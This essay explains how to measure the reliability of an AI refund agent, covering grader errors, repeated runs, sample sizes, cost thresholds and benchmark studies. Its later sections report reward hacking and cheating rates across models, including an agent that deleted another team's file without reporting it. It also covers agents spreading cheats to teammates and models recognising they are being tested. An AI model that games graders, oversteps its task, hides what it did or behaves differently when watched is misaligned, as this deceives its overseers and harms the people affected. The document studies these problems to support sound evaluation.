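People can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for, but they are slow and they disagree, as the 68% figure shows. The maintainers disagreed mostly about the last details, since they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When graders can only pass or fail a patch, these small differences become opposite verdicts. If two of the shop's employees grade the same refunds separately and often disagree, the refund policy probably needs rewriting before anyone measures an agent against it.

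An AI judge is a model that reads the agent's transcript or answer and grades it against written criteria. It is cheap enough to use on every run, and it can check the process as well as the result. Rabanser and colleagues used one on τ-bench to look for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and successful attempts by customers to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues list the AI judge as a limitation of their study because its reliability is in question.

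WebArena's judge accepted empty replies as correct on tasks that had no answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing an AI judge before relying on it, to measure how accurate it is, whether it gives the same verdict twice and how often it agrees with people. They also want it to withstand answers written to manipulate it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a judge that shares the refund agent's model might overlook the agent's mistakes.

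Some evidence suggests that AI judges are good at recognising blatant cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, then checked several ways of detecting it against human review. An AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and extra tests that the agents hadn't seen added very little. This is weaker evidence about borderline cases, where a second opinion would be most useful.

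### Correcting a score for grading errors

If the shop knows how often its grader is wrong, it can correct the score. Let the true-pass rate be the share of good runs that the grader passes, and the false-pass rate the share of failed runs that it passes. The observed rate combines the two:

observed rate = (true rate × true-pass rate) + ((1 − true rate) × false-pass rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

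true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. The grader accepts every good run and half of the bad ones, so it passes 900 + 50 = 950. The shop sees a 95% success rate and a 5% failure rate, when the real failure rate is 10%. Putting the numbers into the formula recovers the truth:

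(0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90

This grader halves the apparent failure rate of any agent. If the shop requires 99% success, an agent that really succeeds 98% of the time will score 99% and pass, even though it fails twice as often as the shop meant to allow.

METR's adjustment is a special case of this formula, with a true-pass rate of 68% and a false-pass rate of zero. It assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they reject 32% of good ones regardless of who wrote them. The adjustment would be too small if the maintainers were harsher on AI-written patches for superficial reasons, and too large if some of the human patches deserved rejection.

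False fails matter more as agents improve. A grader that rejects 2% of good runs barely changes the score of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. But if the grader also catches every bad run, even a perfect agent will average only 98%, and no agent will reach a 99% threshold except by luck. A team might spend months trying to improve an agent whose remaining "failures" are all grading errors.

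To use the formula, the shop has to estimate the grader's error rates. As with human reviewers, it can slip in deliberately wrong refunds and count how many the grader passes. These need to resemble the agent's real errors, because the grader will catch most of them if they are too obvious, and the false-pass rate will look lower than it is. The result is sensitive to this estimate. With an observed success rate of 95% and no false fails, a false-pass rate of 40% implies that the agent fails 8.3% of the time, while a false-pass rate of 60% implies 12.5%. When a grader passes bad runs nearly as often as good ones, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the correction becomes useless.

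It is often easier to check a random sample of the runs that passed. In the example, 50 of the 950 passes are wrong, or about 5.3%. This figure is easy to confuse with the false-pass rate, which is the same 50 runs divided by the 100 that actually failed, or 50%. An employee who rechecked 200 of the passed refunds would expect to find ten or eleven bad ones, and could estimate the true success rate as 95% × 94.7%, or about 90%. The employee should also recheck some of the runs the grader marked as failed, in case it is rejecting good ones.

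### Passing without doing the job

The correction assumes that the false-pass rate is the same for every agent. This assumption fails when agents look for ways to pass grading without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, links reward hacking to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. A model trained this way may learn unintended solutions that still earn the reward, so NIST advises evaluators to consider loopholes in their tests as models become better at solving problems.

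In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

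As Faisal describes it, Gray Swan considers an agent to be cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A grader that measured only free space would have passed the run.

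The differences at the top of the ranking are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and the worst ones is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other organisations define cheating differently, which makes their rates hard to compare. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating when the model goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses an AI monitor to find these runs and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but acknowledges that its search may have missed others. One of NIST's categories of cheating is solution contamination,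 in which an agent uses information it wasn't meant to have and wouldn't have in the real setting.

None of these cheating rates can go straight into the correction formula, which needs the share of failed runs on the shop's own tasks that the grader passes. A cheating rate is a share of all runs, in scenarios designed to reveal cheating. But the differences between models suggest that one grader could have very different false-pass rates for different agents. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 95% if the grader passes half of its failures. An agent that succeeds only 80% of the time scores 98% if its failures look right so often that the grader passes 90% of them. A shop that compared these scores would choose the worse agent.

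The false-pass rate may also depend on an agent's instructions and on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% then cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A false-pass rate that the shop measured on one agent working alone could therefore be much too low for a team of agents that share their work.

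One defence is to keep the agent away from the grading and also check the transcripts. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, does both, following the checklist of Zhu and colleagues. The tested agent has no access to the final test data. A separate agent calculates the score with standard software, never with code the tested agent wrote, and an auditing agent reads every transcript for signs of cheating. The researchers compared the auditing agent's verdicts with human judgement before relying on them. They also ran a pilot on unmodified software projects, which exposed shortcuts that they then closed.

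## How much evidence is enough?

Suppose the shop has an accurate grader and finds that its refund agent succeeds 90% of the time. Two very different agents could have that success rate. If there are ten equally common kinds of refund, Agent A gets nine kinds right every time and the tenth wrong every time. Agent B has a 10% chance of failing on a refund of any kind.

### Two agents with the same success rate

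Running each task several times separates the two. Testers use two measures for this. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and its runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Testers then average each measure over all the tasks. For eight runs, the results are:

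| | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | more than 0.9999 | 0.43 |

Agent B scores close to 1 on pass@8 but only about 0.43 (0.9⁸) on pass^8. pass@k is the right measure when someone can pick the best attempt, as a programmer might after running tests on eight versions of a patch. The shop can't do this with refunds, because each attempt pays out real money. If eight customers make the same request, all eight should get the correct refund, and pass^8 measures how likely that is.

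To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, takes every possible set of *k* runs, and calculates the share of sets with no failure in them. This needs at least *k* runs per task, so five runs of each refund cannot give a direct estimate of pass^8.

A customer who doesn't know which kind of refund she needs has a 10% chance of a bad result from either agent. Agent A is still the better candidate for autonomy, because the shop can narrow the task class to leave out the one kind that it gets wrong. This works only if the shop can recognise the bad cases before the agent acts. If agent A fails whenever the courier's delivery record is wrong, and nobody knows that a record is wrong until a customer complains, the shop can't leave those cases out, and agent A's perfect score on the other nine kinds is of little use.

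Repetition can help agent B, even though narrowing the class does not. The shop could have it work out each refund twice, independently, and pay only when the two answers match. Both answers would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. The agent would pay at most 82% of the refunds and leave the rest to an employee. About 1.2% of its payments would be wrong, instead of 10%. Repetition wouldn't help agent A, because it makes the same mistake twice.

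### How many successes in a row

The shop also needs enough runs to be sure of the rate. Suppose it wants evidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. The shop can choose *n* so that an agent succeeding exactly 99% of the time would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score. Setting *p*ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

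*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*p*)

| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The middle column is roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable failure rate, so a rate one-tenth as high requires about ten times as many runs.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that an agent below the required rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is good enough. A pass is much weaker evidence if the shop kept testing until something passed. If it tries 20 versions of an agent, all of them just below 99%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score on 299 runs.

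With one failure in 299 runs, the shop can claim a success rate of only about 98.4% at the same confidence. It could have planned a test of 473 runs with one failure allowed, but it shouldn't switch to that test after seeing the failure. If it does, an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing, which is higher than the original calculation allowed because the agent gets a second chance. If the team repairs the cause of the failure, the repaired agent is a new version and the count starts again.

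The test can also fail good agents. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and even one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. A good agent may therefore fail only because the test was too short. Longer tests that allow a few failures reject fewer good agents, but they require more runs.

The formula assumes that the grader is right, that the runs are independent, and that they come from real use. If the grader passes half of all failed runs, 299 graded successes support a claimed success rate of only about 98%.

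Repeating the same task many times is a common way to break the assumption that runs are independent. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100 equally common kinds of refund and always fails on one of them. If the shop tests 300 refunds picked at random, it has about a 5% chance of missing the problem. If it picks 30 at random and runs each one ten times, that chance rises to 74%, even though the total is still 300 runs. Repeated runs show whether the agent is consistent, but the shop needs to test a wide range of refunds to find any kinds that always fail.

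Failures in the field also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases from four companies in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode on a public road in California (a "disengagement") between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. If the events are treated as independent, Waymo's improvement over time was 1.9 times its standard error, which looks like weak evidence of progress. Correcting for the extra variation reduced this to 1.3 times the standard error, too little for the researchers to distinguish the improvement from no change. Refund failures could cluster in the same way if a payment service broke down for an afternoon.

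Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents in general, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will meet or what conditions it will work in. But a shop that uses an agent for a narrow class of tasks, such as refunds, can define a failure and draw test cases at random from last month's requests. Cases that an employee made up would not support the same conclusion about the agent's reliability, however many there were.

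### Failures too rare to test for

These numbers become impractical when a failure must be very rare. Suppose the shop wants evidence that its agent pays a stranger less than once in a million refunds. It would need about three million runs without such a payment, which would take 41 years at 200 refunds a day. Simulated customers would speed this up, but the conclusion would then depend on how closely they resembled real ones.

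Aviation has faced this problem for decades. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing by testing alone that this target is met would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous flying for one aircraft, or 34 years for 10,000 aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluding that testing cannot establish such low failure rates in any practical amount of time.

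They also considered combining several separately built programs as a way around the problem. For the shop, this would mean adding a second agent that must agree before any money moves. If each agent makes a given mistake once in 1,000 refunds, and the mistakes are independent, both will make it on the same refund once in a million. The shop could test each agent with 2,995 runs and multiply the two rates.

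This estimate holds only if the two agents fail independently. To check that directly, the shop has to measure how often both fail together, which again takes three million runs. It can't safely assume independence either, since agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If the second agent repeats even a tenth of the first one's mistakes, both will fail together once in 10,000 refunds, a hundred times as often as the shop expected. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence of independence.

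They recommend deliberately looking for rare failures, because random tests may seldom include the most dangerous conditions. Engineers call this accelerated testing. A team can run the system through more cycles than it would go through in normal use, give it corrupted or hostile inputs, or make its tools fail. The shop might test hundreds of orders that each involve payment with two cards, a partial return and a changed address.

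This finds more failures for the same effort, but the test's failure rate is not the rate in ordinary use. If the agent fails on 5% of these difficult orders, and they make up 2% of all orders, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The shop can do this calculation only for conditions it has thought of and whose frequency it knows.

For the rarest and most harmful mistakes, then, the shop needs a reason to expect safety besides a count of successes. It could, for example, use a payment tool that rejects any card not used for the order. The shop can inspect and test that small piece of ordinary software far more thoroughly than it can test how a language model responds to every possible customer.

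### A threshold based on costs

So far the 99% requirement has come from nowhere in particular. One way to choose it is to compare the cost of an employee's review with the cost of the failures that the review prevents. Let *q* be the agent's failure rate, *L* the loss from a failure, *c* the cost of one review and *d* the share of failures that the reviewer catches. (In the earlier formula for an unattended agent, *c* stood for the share of failures caught.)

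Without review, the expected cost of failures per refund is *qL*. With review, the shop pays *c* every time and still suffers the failures that the reviewer misses, for a total of *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. Acting without review is cheaper when

*qL* < *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*

Subtracting *q*(1 − *d*)*L* from both sides leaves *qdL* < *c*, or

*q* < *c* / (*dL*)

Suppose a review costs $2 and catches 80% of failures. If each failure costs $500, skipping the review saves money only when the failure rate is below 2 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.5%, so the agent needs a success rate above 99.5%. If each failure costs $50, the required success rate drops to 95%. The same agent could therefore qualify to issue small refunds alone but still need approval for large ones.

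The quantity *qd* is the share of all refunds that a reviewer correctly stops. The shop can measure it while employees are still approving refunds, without knowing *q* or *d* separately. For $500 errors, review costs more than it saves if employees correctly stop fewer than 0.4% of refunds, since $2 is 0.4% of $500. By the sample-size formula, 748 consecutive reviewed refunds without a correct stop would support that conclusion at 95% confidence. For $50 errors, 74 would be enough.

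An employee who approves everything out of habit will produce a spotless record for any agent, so that record is no evidence that the agent is good. The formula correctly implies that this employee's reviews waste $2 each. Similarly, if reviewers caught only 20% of failures, the required success rate for $500 errors would fall from 99.5% to 98%. The shop might do better to improve its reviews than to abolish them.

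The formula also leaves out several things that could change the decision:

- *L* is an average. A hundred failures that cost $500 each have the same average as 99 harmless ones and a single loss of $50,000, but only the second pattern might bankrupt a small shop.
- *L* may rise once the reviews stop. An employee who sees three identical mistakes in a morning can switch the agent off, while an unattended agent might repeat the mistake a thousand times.
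- The failure rate may rise too, if dishonest customers discover a request that fools the agent and share it.
- Some losses fall on other people. If the agent reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the shop's own bill may be much smaller than the harm.
- Reviews delay refunds, and reviewers sometimes reject good ones. Counting these costs would make autonomy more attractive.

The result is best treated as a minimum for ordinary, insurable mistakes. An agent that falls short of it loses the shop money even without counting rarer harms.

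### The Princeton reliability study

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to measure what a success rate leaves out. It tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. The researchers used the 165 questions in its validation split. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks that had passed a check for errors. The paper describes running each task five times under identical conditions. Where they could, the researchers also set the models' "temperature", which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. They acknowledge that this may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for the highest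 accuracy.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways that kept its meaning but added the typos, abbreviations and fragments of ordinary messages. They also introduced faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of the agents' tool calls. In other runs, they changed the format of dates, times and field names. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

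From these runs the researchers calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of its runs that succeeded |
| | Actions (two metrics) | How similar the runs are in their mix of actions, and in the order of those actions |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and similar measures vary between runs |
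| Robustness | Faults, environment, wording (three metrics) | Success rate under the changed condition divided by the normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and actual success |
| | Discrimination | The chance that a successful run received higher confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
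| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in runs that had one |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

On outcome consistency, Agent A scores 1 on every task, including those it always fails. Agent B scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 if the shop measures it over many runs. With only a few runs, the metric overstates consistency. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average if measured over five runs.

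According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that accompanies the paper, a preprint contained a mistake in this metric. The old formula gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so a task that an agent completed four times in five counted the same as one it completed about half the time. The researchers also blocked three ways for agents to get the GAIA answers, including opening a file in a folder they could access and finding copies online.

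The table gives the corrected results for four of the agents. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from the tracker's Google page, *Provider*. The GAIA figures come from *Benchmark*, and GPT-5.5's summary is in *Agent*.

| Agent and benchmark | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Wording | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
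|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
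| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The gap is real, but its size depends partly on the scales used for scoring. Averaged over both benchmarks, every agent scored at least 0.84 on robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score and so had little room to rise. The scores on individual dimensions are more useful to the shop than the overall score.

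**Consistency.** On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku succeeds 13% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79%, but both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. Claude 3 Haiku is consistent because it nearly always fails, so the shop has to read this metric alongside the success rate.

GPT-5.5's τ-bench results resemble agent A more than agent B. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published scores fit three. A success rate of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks, three runs each), while five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives that percentage. If there were three runs, GPT-5.5's consistency score implies that it succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks and had mixed results on five. Its pass^3 is then about 0.7, and its pass@3 about 0.9. An agent with a 79.5% chance of success on every task would have a pass^3 of only 0.5.

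The agents repeated the same mix of actions more consistently than the same order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order. The order doesn't matter in much research work, but a refund agent must check a customer's identity before paying her. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

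Most agents coped well with faults in 20% of calls, but GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its normal success rate on GAIA. The test was milder than it sounds because most of the faults were temporary. In the published procedure, the software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 10% of faults remain after all three retries, so about 2% of calls end in a lasting error.

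Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its success rate and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. The researchers suggest that a misread request does less damage on τ-bench because the agent has only a few valid actions. On the open web, the same misreading can lead it to run an entirely different search. A shop that tests its agent on neatly written requests could therefore overestimate how well it handles real customers.

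**Predictability.** Calibration has improved noticeably, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.89 on τ-bench, up from 0.73 for GPT-5.2. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks can be well calibrated by reporting 80% confidence on every task, which doesn't help identify the ones it will fail. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 on τ-bench and 0.57 on GAIA, despite having the highest success rate of the four agents on both.

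This matters for agents like A, which the shop can trust only if it can spot the bad cases in advance. The researchers tested whether agents would succeed more often if they skipped the tasks they were least confident about. On τ-bench, this helped most models no more than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a benefit, and it was modest. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing each task, when a refund would already have gone out. The shop would do better to group refunds by features it can see, such as the amount or the number of cards, and measure the success rate for each group.

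**Safety.** The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. On τ-bench, an AI judge found violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs and about 6% of GPT-5.5's. The judge rated the severity of each violation, and the researchers gave low severity a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. They calculate safety as

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

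For GPT-5.5 this is 1 − (0.064 × 0.60), or about 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average and treat it as a hard limit, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset a poor safety score. Adding GPT-5.5's safety score as a fourth equal part would raise its overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90, even though the agent broke a rule in about one run in 16. The safety score is itself an average, so an agent could behave perfectly in 99% of runs, cause a catastrophe in the other 1%, and still score 0.99. A shop should therefore also count the agent's most severe violations separately.

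The study is better suited to comparing models than to approving one for unattended work. Even if an agent had succeeded on all 26 airline tasks, and these were a random sample of real requests, the sample-size formula would support only a success rate of at least 89%, at 95% confidence. For the 165 GAIA questions, the figure would be 98.2%. The researchers also tested only one harness per benchmark, and the same models could get quite different results with another.

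### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports complete confidence.

They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents have not reached on realistic benchmarks. Below that, two agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways, as A and B do. An agent can also do well on a benchmark and then fail when someone words the request differently. They expect the gap to persist because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

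This last point is weaker for the shop than for researchers. The shop's refunds don't get harder every year, so an agent might eventually handle them almost perfectly. Outcome consistency would then have to rise too, because its average cannot fall below (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the overall success rate. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% success and 0.996 at 99.9%. At that level, measuring consistency separately adds almost no information.

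A high success rate doesn't establish that an agent is robust or safe. An agent that handled 99.9% of last month's refunds correctly may do worse after the payment service changes its date format. The rate also doesn't show whether the one failure in 1,000 was a duplicate apology or a payment to a thief.

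## Do test results hold in real use?

A success rate measured in a test may not hold when the tasks, tools, customers or model change. Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on a random sample of last month's requests and 99% of the runs succeed. Next month, customers may want different things, the courier may change how it reports deliveries, and the agent may handle real people differently from simulated ones. Any of these could change the success rate, even if the shop ran the test properly.

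### Different tasks

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. An agent attempts each project, and its score is the share of projects on which people judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

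The last two models look much stronger on better-defined tasks. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answer questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. Over three runs of 226 questions, Opus 5.5 reached the right conclusion 89% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 81%. Part of the gap between these scores and the freelance scores comes from how success is judged, since the freelance index compares a whole piece of work with a professional's and the satellite test checks a conclusion. Even so, predictions of freelance performance based on the satellite scores would have been badly wrong. The freelance scores are no better a guide to performance on refunds, which are short tasks governed by a written policy.

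Even within one task class, a change in the mix of requests can move the success rate. Suppose the agent gets 99.5% of ordinary refunds right but only 80% of those for orders paid with two cards. If two-card orders make up 5% of requests, the overall failure rate is

(0.95 × 0.5%) + (0.05 × 20%) ≈ 1.5%

After a Christmas gift-card promotion, two-card orders rise to 20% of requests, and the failure rate becomes

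(0.80 × 0.5%) + (0.20 × 20%) = 4.4%

The agent fails three times as often even though it is as good as before. A shop that kept only the overall rate would have no warning, but it could have calculated the new rate before the promotion began if it had recorded a separate rate for each kind of order.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon describes how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

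The curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × 4^(−1/β). METR's estimates for two models released in November 2025 show how far apart the two horizons can be:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
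| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Newer models have surpassed both of these, so the lengths are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Opus 4.5 had a much longer horizon at 50% success and a slightly shorter one at 80%, though the estimates were too uncertain for the five-minute difference at 80% to mean much. Someone choosing an agent to work unattended would care more about the 80% horizon, and would ideally want to know the 99% horizon. The curve for Opus 4.5 puts that at about seven seconds. This figure is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond the tasks used to fit it, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance at very high success rates.

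AISI found that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete on their own (their "horizon") was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Longer horizons also improve success on short tasks, though less than one might expect. If the Opus 4.5 curve kept its shape, cutting the odds of failure tenfold on a task of fixed length would require a horizon about 51 times as long. That is nearly six doublings, or more than two years at five months per doubling.

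### Unusual requests and changed tools

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often do worse when someone rewords a request. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked at a similar problem on questions most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

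Much of that fall comes from requiring several answers to all be right. If four independent answers are each right 97% of the time, all four will be right only 89% of the time.

The shop can't use the benchmark to estimate how often its own agent will fail. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so hard questions are more common in the set than in ordinary use. The models also answered each prompt in a single turn, without the tools or instructions an agent would have. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. An agent handling refunds may therefore read the order records perfectly and still misjudge a customer's photo of a cracked kettle.

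The best agents' scores seem to drop less when an identical question is repeated and every answer must be right. In the satellite test, Opus 5.5 fell from 89% on single runs to 85% when all three runs had to be right. If its errors had been independent across runs, it would have fallen to 70%. It got 20 questions wrong every time and 13 wrong some of the time, a pattern closer to Agent A's than to Agent B's. GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent of the 12 models, fell from 40% to 19%.

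Tools change as well. When the Princeton researchers introduced faults into tool calls, the faults appeared to the agents as timeouts or errors. Pan and colleagues describe a less visible failure, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that has been replaced, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have broken. The shop would have the same problem if it shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 but left the old policy in the folder the agent searches.

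### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In its own assessment, OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes that assessment in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

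The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, not the share in which it was convinced of this or acted differently as a result. The test also examined whether the model behaved as its developers intended, not whether it finished customers' tasks. The figure therefore gives the shop no reason to adjust a refund agent's success rate by any particular amount. It does undermine the assumption that an agent under test behaves as if the idea of a test had never come up.

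A figure from Anthropic comes closer to measuring how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators use tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

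Test results are better evidence of what an agent can do than of what it will choose to do in real use. An agent that calculates a refund correctly in a test can do the calculation, even if it suspected it was being tested, because suspicion can't give it an ability it lacks. But an agent that always checks identity in a test might skip the check when a real customer is in a hurry.

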